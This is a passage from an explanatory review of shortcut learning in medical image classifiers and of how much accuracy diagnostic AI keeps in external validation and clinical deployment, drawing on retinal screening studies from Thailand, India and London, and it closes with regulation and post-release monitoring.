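Li and colleagues' own method, a generative classifier, uses no shortcut labels. It learns how likely the picture is given each label, $p(x\mid y)$, whereas an ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the picture. It then chooses the label with the highest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. For images, they used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a new picture, they add noise to it, have the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and choose the label that gives the smallest error.

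An ordinary classifier can stop learning once the background gives the right answer, but a generative one also has to model the bird. These are the results for networks trained from random weights:

| Benchmark | Internal accuracy, ordinary | Internal accuracy, generative | Worst group or new hospital, ordinary | Worst group or new hospital, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
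| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |

The image generator had 395 million weights and the ordinary network had 26 million. Size does not seem to explain the difference in performance, since larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, and the generative method also did better on text when both models had the same design and size. The Camelyon17 result is less certain because ordinary networks with similar internal accuracy vary widely in accuracy at the new hospital.

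Generative classifiers suit the Waterbirds dataset because the bird always determines the label, but their advantage may not carry over to diseases with unreliable signs. Even a perfect generative classifier would rely on the background in the ward example, because Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities of illness as before. The method can correct for slow learning of the disease sign, but not for a shortcut that is the better predictor.

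Li and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested simple linear versions of both kinds of classifier on artificial data. When the real cue was almost perfectly reliable, the generative version gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 examples. When they made the real cue noisier, so that using it alone would give the right answer about 95% of the time, the generative version did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data. They also say that classifying each picture takes an impractical amount of computing.

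### Shortcuts come in multiples

A method that suppresses one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using pictures of cars in which both the background and an object beside the car matched the type of car. Many methods that reduced reliance on one of these cues increased reliance on the other. The researchers also found that networks trained on the widely used ImageNet dataset relied on a previously unnoticed shortcut, a watermark common in its pictures of cartons.

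The ward example shows how this can happen. Suppose the hospital also used different cameras for ill and healthy people, and the camera matches the diagnosis 90% of the time, independently of the other cues. The background multiplies or divides the odds of illness by 19, the camera by 9 and pallor by 4. Any two of these cues together outweigh the third, so the best rule is a majority vote. At a clinic where the background and camera are both useless, this rule is right 65% of the time.

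Now the developer rebalances the data by background. The camera still predicts the diagnosis correctly 90% of the time and is a stronger predictor than pallor, so the best rule uses only the camera. That rule is 50% accurate at the same clinic. Removing the background shortcut has made the model worse there, although its worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by background, has risen to 90%.

Müller and Berens raise the same concern about the pooled COVID-19 X-rays. Boland and colleagues tested two artificial shortcuts together, and their student network still did better than networks trained with group DRO or JTT. But each shortcut accompanied a different diagnosis, and the teacher's images contained neither shortcut. Rebalancing on several labelled cues is possible in principle, but ten yes-or-no cues and two diagnoses produce 2,048 groups, most of which would be empty in a medical collection.

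### When the removed cue was useful

Boland and colleagues point out that disentanglement assumes the removed cue is unrelated to the diagnosis, which may not be true. In the original ward example, switching to the pallor rule lowers accuracy at the hospital by 15 points and improves it only in places where the background gives the right answer less than 80% of the time.

Removing information about a proxy such as sex or age can permanently reduce a model's accuracy. Suppose a disease affects 30% of men and 10% of women everywhere, and that a man and a woman both have a visible sign that doubles the odds of illness. A model that uses sex gives the man a probability of 46% and the woman 18%. If developers remove all information about sex, and equal numbers of men and women use the model, both get 33%. The model now underestimates the man's risk and overestimates the woman's, and it would do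 so at any hospital.

Whether to remove a cue depends on whether its link to the disease will hold where people use the model, and developers can't tell that from the training pictures alone. When the cue is the patient's sex, they can avoid part of this problem by training the image model not to rely on it and then combining the model's score with the patient's recorded sex in a separate formula. A new clinic could adjust that formula to its own patients without retraining the image model.

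### Changing how the data are collected

If the hospital photographs everyone in the same room with the same camera, in an order unrelated to their health, the background, lighting, file format and camera noise no longer predict the diagnosis. Neither do other cues of this kind that nobody has thought of. A model trained in the ordinary way can then learn to use pallor, and the developer needs no shortcut labels. This is the main advantage over the special training methods, nearly all of which require someone to name the cue, find exceptions to it or assemble clean pictures.

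A smaller collection of images can be better than a larger one. Müller and Berens cite a finding by DeGrave and colleagues that carefully selecting X-rays improved performance on outside data, even though it left fewer images. Pooling images from more sources can create a shortcut, as it did with those X-rays.

Photographing everyone in a standard room does not remove cues that come from the patients themselves, such as age differences between ill and healthy people or the effects of treatment. Removing those cues takes a study like the one proposed for autism, in which patients are photographed before diagnosis and treatment. Such a study is slow and expensive for rare diseases, and a study of ten-year survival would need ten years of follow-up.

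Researchers who already have a large archive could add a small number of new photographs designed to separate the cues. Fel and colleagues needed only 64 birds on two backgrounds to find the direction that represented the background. Similarly, the anaemia researchers could photograph a few dozen people both on the ward and elsewhere on the same day, as in the two-room test for autism. They could use some of these pairs to train the network to ignore the difference between the places and the rest to check whether it does.

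## What happens to accuracy in clinics and on people's phones

A developer who has removed every known shortcut still has to find out how well the model works for patients elsewhere. The usual steps are an internal test, external validation on stored images from another hospital, and prospective use on new images as patients arrive. Accuracy can fall at each step, often for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, and a tool that stays accurate may still not help anyone. In *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, Navarro-Ballester (2026) separates technical validity (the tool scores well on a dataset) from workflow validity (it fits into the clinic's work) and clinical validity (it changes treatment or improves patients' health), and argues that most studies examine only technical validity.

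### From the internal test to another hospital

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies from 2015 to 2021 that had tested networks on both internal and outside data. Of the 86 networks, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, AUROC fell by at least 0.10 for 21 networks, fell by between 0.05 and 0.10 for another 21, changed by less than 0.05 for 40, and rose by 0.05 or more for only four.

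The figure of 81% overstates the problem. The outside datasets were typically small, and a network that works equally well in both places will score lower on the outside data about half the time by chance. But chance should produce as many large gains as large losses, and there were 42 losses of at least 0.05 and only four gains of that size. So a large share of these networks, probably a little under half, really do perform worse on outside data.

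Networks that nobody has tested on outside data may do worse than those that have been tested. Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* reports that only 83 of the 6,018 papers considered in a review by Yu and colleagues (1.4%) used outside data. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge possible publication bias. A team whose network fails at a second hospital has little reason to publish the result.

The review doesn't show how much of the loss comes from shortcuts, and Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop. Some of the drop may reflect an inflated internal score rather than a real loss of accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a preprint review, describes how this happens with MRI scans. If researchers shuffle individual slices instead of patients, slices from one patient end up in both the training set and the test set, and the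 network can score well by recognising the patient. Gao warns against a similar mistake, duplicating rare cases before splitting the data. An outside test removes these advantages along with any shortcut specific to the hospital.

Newer reviews disagree about the size of the loss. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found a median drop in AUROC of only about 0.03, but just six studies of CT and MRI met its criteria. *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* (Musa, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) covers 50 studies and reports losses of 10–25% on unseen populations. It selected studies that addressed differences between populations, and researchers are more likely to write such a paper when the loss is large. Correction methods recovered 5–15%, but Musa and colleagues say external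 validation does not support these gains.

Musa and colleagues also point out that hospitals differ in how they define and record a disease. Suppose one hospital labels an X-ray "pneumonia" whenever a radiologist mentions the possibility, as Mount Sinai's software did, and another requires a confirmed diagnosis. Even if a network interprets the lungs perfectly, its predictions won't match the labels at one of the hospitals, and changing the image features it uses can't fix the mismatch.

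Differences between patients can also hide a shortcut. People in poorer regions often see a doctor later, when their disease is more advanced and usually easier to spot. If a network's shortcut stopped working there, the easier cases could offset the lost accuracy and leave its overall score almost unchanged.

### A wrong threshold or a real loss

Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity (the share of healthy people a model clears) suffers most at a new hospital, with drops of up to 24 percentage points. Their own figures don't really support this as a general pattern. Four of the six studies report both sensitivity and specificity at both places:

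| Task | Sensitivity | Specificity | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, influenza or neither, chest CT | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% | 2.31 → 2.32 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% | 2.22 → 2.08 |
| Cancer, MRI (another network) | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% | 2.16 → 2.11 |
| Fractures of the neck, CT | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% | 2.59 → 1.60 |

Specificity rose in two of the four and fell by one point in another. The whole pattern comes from the study of neck fractures.

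The last column is a calculation from the other two. If the scores of ill and healthy people both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{sensitivity})+\Phi^{-1}(\text{specificity}).$$

Moving the threshold raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum changes only if the network has become better or worse at telling the groups apart. For the chest CT network, the sum is nearly the same at both places. At the new hospital it missed more ill people and raised fewer false alarms, as expected if all its scores had dropped slightly. A new threshold would probably restore the old balance between missed cases and false alarms.

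The neck fracture network became worse at distinguishing patients with fractures from those without, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. The new patients were older, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans reduced the network's accuracy. That would be a difference in case mix or image quality, not a shortcut. The study was small, with 50 patients who had a fracture and 50 who did not. If the researchers measured the 70% specificity on the 50 without fractures, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%.

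### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy is one of the few that researchers have followed from the laboratory into routine use. In a 2016 study, a Google network had an AUROC of 0.991 on a standard set of retinal photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Google's first chance to try such a system in ordinary clinics came in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in ten minutes.

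For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to reject poor ones, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light.

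Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses who saw no sign of disease in the picture thought many of these trips unnecessary, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs. The system also had to upload each image, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said her clinic had managed only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

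Rejected photographs don't lower accuracy as researchers usually calculate it, because they have no prediction to count as wrong. In a hypothetical example, a system detects 90% of ill people and clears 90% of healthy ones whenever it accepts the photograph. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, it refers 180 people if it accepts every picture. If it rejects 21% of the pictures regardless of disease, and the clinic refers those patients too, referrals rise to 352 but include only about two more ill people. If half the people with rejected photographs don't go to their referral appointment, about 18 of the 100 ill people go undetected, compared with 10 when the system accepts every picture.

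Rejecting a blurred picture is still safer than guessing. Google's team considered adjusting the model to handle imperfect photographs and letting nurses judge borderline cases. Better lighting might have helped as much as improving the model.

The same system also made some nurses far more productive. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one had screened 1,000 patients on her own.

### Later results from Thailand, India and England

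*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) prospectively measured the accuracy of a deep learning system in 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while the regional specialists who checked each image detected 84.8%. Among the other patients, the system correctly cleared 95.4% and the specialists 95.5%.

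So the system lost little diagnostic accuracy in the clinic, but the practical problems remained. Retinal Physician reports that it rejected 8% to 39% of images in this study. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some for signs of disease and others for unreadable photographs or poor eyesight. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, argues that feasibility and the effect on care are more informative than accuracy. The unanswered questions it lists include whether patients are more likely to follow up on a referral made on the spot.

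*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) checked the system after its release. Aravind Eye Hospital had used it to screen 600,000 patients, and American ophthalmologists regraded photographs from about 1% of them, taken at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The system detected 97.0% of severe cases and classed 96.4% of the other patients as not severe. It graded the remaining severe cases too low, but still high enough for a referral. These figures exclude 596 people, 13% of the sample, whose photographs were too poor to grade, leaving 3,941 patients.

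Only 50.7% of the patients whom the system graded as severe had severe disease. This was because severe disease was rare, not because the network was faulty. Only 3.7% of patients had it, so wrongly flagging even 3.6% of the patients without it produced about as many false alarms as correct detections. At an eye hospital where 20% of patients had severe disease, 87% of the system's severe grades would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

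*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, is the largest comparison of competing systems. It tested eight commercial systems on photographs from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in London. No vendor had used the photographs for training or could see the human grades. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most dangerous stage, and between 83.7% and 98.7% of all cases that needed a referral. The English screening programme requires more than 85% from its human graders.

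False alarms varied much more. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the best system flagged 4.3% and the worst 61.4%. England plans to have human graders look at every flagged case. Retinal Physician calculates that the best system would spare them about 1.7 million of 2.2 million yearly screenings, and the worst 572,000. Some of the variation may be due to vendors choosing different thresholds, and some to unreadable photographs, which counted as positive.

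Only eight of the 25 companies that Rudnicka and colleagues invited took part, and a company that expects a poor result is likely to decline. An earlier American comparison found worse results. Seven systems, whose names the researchers withheld, detected between 51% and 86% of cases in photographs of 23,724 veterans, according to Retinal Physician. The two studies used different systems, patients and grading rules, and these figures don't show which difference mattered most.

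Retinopathy screening probably transfers better than many other uses because the disease is visible in the photograph, and human graders diagnose it from the same image the network uses. A blood value or a date of death comes from a source other than the photograph, and the face may show only a weak trace of it. The success of retinal screening is therefore poor evidence that the face models are reliable.

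### Finding the cause of a loss

A clinic that sees a tool's accuracy fall needs to know why, because the remedies differ. These are typical signs of each cause:

| Cause | What the clinic would see | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold no longer fits | Sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions, and AUROC stays about the same | A new threshold |
| Different case mix | Accuracy recovers when the clinic compares patients of similar age and severity | Separate results for each group, or new training data |
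| Poor photographs | Errors and rejections are concentrated in dark or blurred pictures | Lighting, training for staff, retakes |
| Shortcut | Errors are concentrated where the cue and the diagnosis disagree, even in sharp pictures of typical cases | New data or a different training method |
| Workflow | Predictions are right, but patients wait, leave or never reach a specialist | A change in how the clinic works |

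The causes can overlap. Suppose a network raises the score of every X-ray from a portable scanner by the same amount, and a new hospital uses only portable scanners. The resulting errors look like those from a wrong threshold, and a new threshold will fix them. But the network still relies on the shortcut, and it will make new errors once the hospital buys a fixed scanner for its healthier patients.

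Developers can separate the effect of the camera from that of the patients by photographing the same people with the old and new equipment, as in the two-room test for autism. They can also run several copies of the network on the new pictures, as D'Amour and colleagues did.

Workflow deserves as much attention as the network's errors because it can have a larger effect on how many cases are found. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, described in Retinal Physician, everyone offered automated screening at the point of care completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral. A program that detects 85% of cases would find 85 of every 100 if everyone were screened, while a specialist who misses nothing but sees only 22% of patients would find about 22, assuming those who attend are no more likely to be ill than the rest.

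### Photographs taken with phones

A phone can replace an expensive retinal camera if it has the right optics. Ophthalmology Times' *Offline smartphone AI accurately detects DR, glaucoma, and AMD in real-world study* (2026) describes a program that runs on a smartphone-based retinal camera and checks for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. It detected 99.3% of people with any retinal disease and correctly identified 95.7% of people without one. The ophthalmologists who supplied the reference diagnoses did not know the program's results. The program works without an internet connection, so it would avoid the upload delays that Thai nurses complained about.

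Detecting "any retinal disease" is easier than naming the right one, and a model can score high on the combined category while doing less well on a single condition. The device is also a point-of-care retinal camera, whereas someone who photographs their own face or skin at home has no specialist optics and chooses the distance, angle and light. Bárdos-Deák and colleagues found that turning the head can add years to the error of an age estimate.

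The people who use a phone app also differ from the patients in a clinic. A skin classifier might detect 90% of melanomas and clear 90% of harmless moles (these numbers are also invented). In a specialist clinic where 30% of the photographed lesions are melanomas, a positive result would be right 79% of the time. If only 1% of the lesions that people photograph at home are melanomas, a positive result would be right about 8% of the time, even with the same sensitivity, specificity and AUROC. An app that advertises the clinic's 79% would therefore mislead nearly everyone who gets a positive result at home.

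A skin classifier's sensitivity and specificity would probably change between clinic photographs and those people take at home. Doctors photograph lesions they have already judged suspicious, sometimes with ink or a ruler beside them. People at home photograph insect bites, scars and rashes that the training set may not contain. Blur or a warm lamp can change the colours the classifier depends on. A test on clinic photographs does not measure these effects, so an app needs a test on pictures its intended users have taken.

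### Differences between groups of patients

The London study was big enough to compare groups of patients, because the local screening programme serves large white, Black and South Asian populations. All eight systems detected similar shares of the more advanced retinopathy cases in every group by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation. False alarm rates among people with no visible retinopathy were less even, differing between groups by 0.5 to 44 percentage points within a single system.

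A gap of that size doesn't have to come from a shortcut. Rudnicka and colleagues note that cataracts, which mainly affect older people, can obscure the retina. A system flags photographs it can't read, so older people would get more false alarms even if the system relied only on signs of retinopathy. Human graders have a similar problem. They correctly referred 99.4% of people under 30 with active proliferative retinopathy but only 91.7% of those aged 75 and over.

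Pigment could also affect the quality of retinal photographs. Ethnicity is a crude way to test for this, because pigment varies widely within ethnic groups. Retinal Physician describes a retinal pigment score that a computer calculates from the photograph, and the scores of different ethnic groups overlap substantially. Developers could check accuracy across the range of scores, as D'Amour and colleagues did with the Fitzpatrick scale for skin. According to Retinal Physician, image-based programs perform worse on darker skin in other clinical fields, but the study it cites tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, which is not a diagnostic task.

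A correction that reduces a gap between demographic groups at one hospital may not work at another, as Yang and colleagues found for chest X-rays in 2024. According to Suleman and colleagues' summary of those results, networks that relied less on demographic cues tended to be more accurate and fairer in new settings.

Correcting for a difference between groups can backfire. Suppose a network gives ill people in group A an average score of 1 and healthy people −1, with a standard deviation of 1, so that a threshold of 0 detects 84% of the ill. At the first hospital, ill people in group B average only 0.5, perhaps because of how staff photograph them. The developer lowers group B's threshold to −0.5, and the network now detects 84% of the ill in both groups.

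At a second hospital, staff photograph everyone in the same way, and both groups have the scores that group A had at the first. The lower threshold detects 93% of ill people in group B, but it also gives false alarms to 31% of healthy people in that group, compared with 16% in group A. Lowering the threshold has created an unfairness that the uncorrected network would not have had at this hospital. Correcting the photography, which caused the original problem, would have worked at both hospitals.

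### Approval and monitoring after release

Regulators can approve a tool that has not passed a test in a clinic. By June 2024, the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 devices that use AI, 723 of them for radiology. Of the 717 radiology devices with available documentation, 208 (29%) had undergone clinical testing of any kind and only 33 (5%) had undergone prospective testing, according to an analysis cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. The FDA authorised the devices without clinical testing on other evidence, presumably including tests on stored images. MIT Technology Review noted in 2020 that neither FDA nor European standards explicitly required a tool to improve patients' health.

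In the European Union, software intended for diagnosis can count as a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation and fall under the high-risk rules of the AI Act. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, these laws require not only good test results but also risk management, technical documentation, clinical evaluation, human oversight and monitoring after release. The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

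European certification is little help in comparing products. All eight systems in the London study had the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, but their false alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. To choose between certified products, a health service has to test them on its own patients, as the London researchers did.

Testing a network once before purchase is not enough. Even if the network stays the same, it can gradually lose accuracy as hospitals replace scanners, update software and change which patients they examine. Doctors may not notice, because they usually find out what was wrong with the people the system flagged but not with those it cleared. In the arrangement that British researchers have evaluated, human graders therefore check all flagged cases and a random 10% of the cleared ones.

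The Indian programme shows how much checking this takes. Its sample of more than 4,500 patients, collected over more than four and a half years at 45 sites, contained only 146 with severe retinopathy. That is about 32 a year, or three per site over the whole period. This was enough to estimate the system's overall sensitivity to within a few percentage points, but it could not have revealed if a faulty camera at one clinic was making the system miss half the severe cases there.

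Clinics can watch for local problems more easily by recording the share of photographs the system rejects and the share it flags each week, since neither figure requires a diagnosis. If a site that normally flags 10% of its patients suddenly flags 20%, the cause could be a new camera, a dirty lens or a real change in who is attending. Regrading a few dozen recent photographs from that site would often show which. Weekly tracking would not reveal a shortcut that had caused errors at a steady rate from the first day, so a new site should also compare the system with human graders on its own patients before relying on the results.
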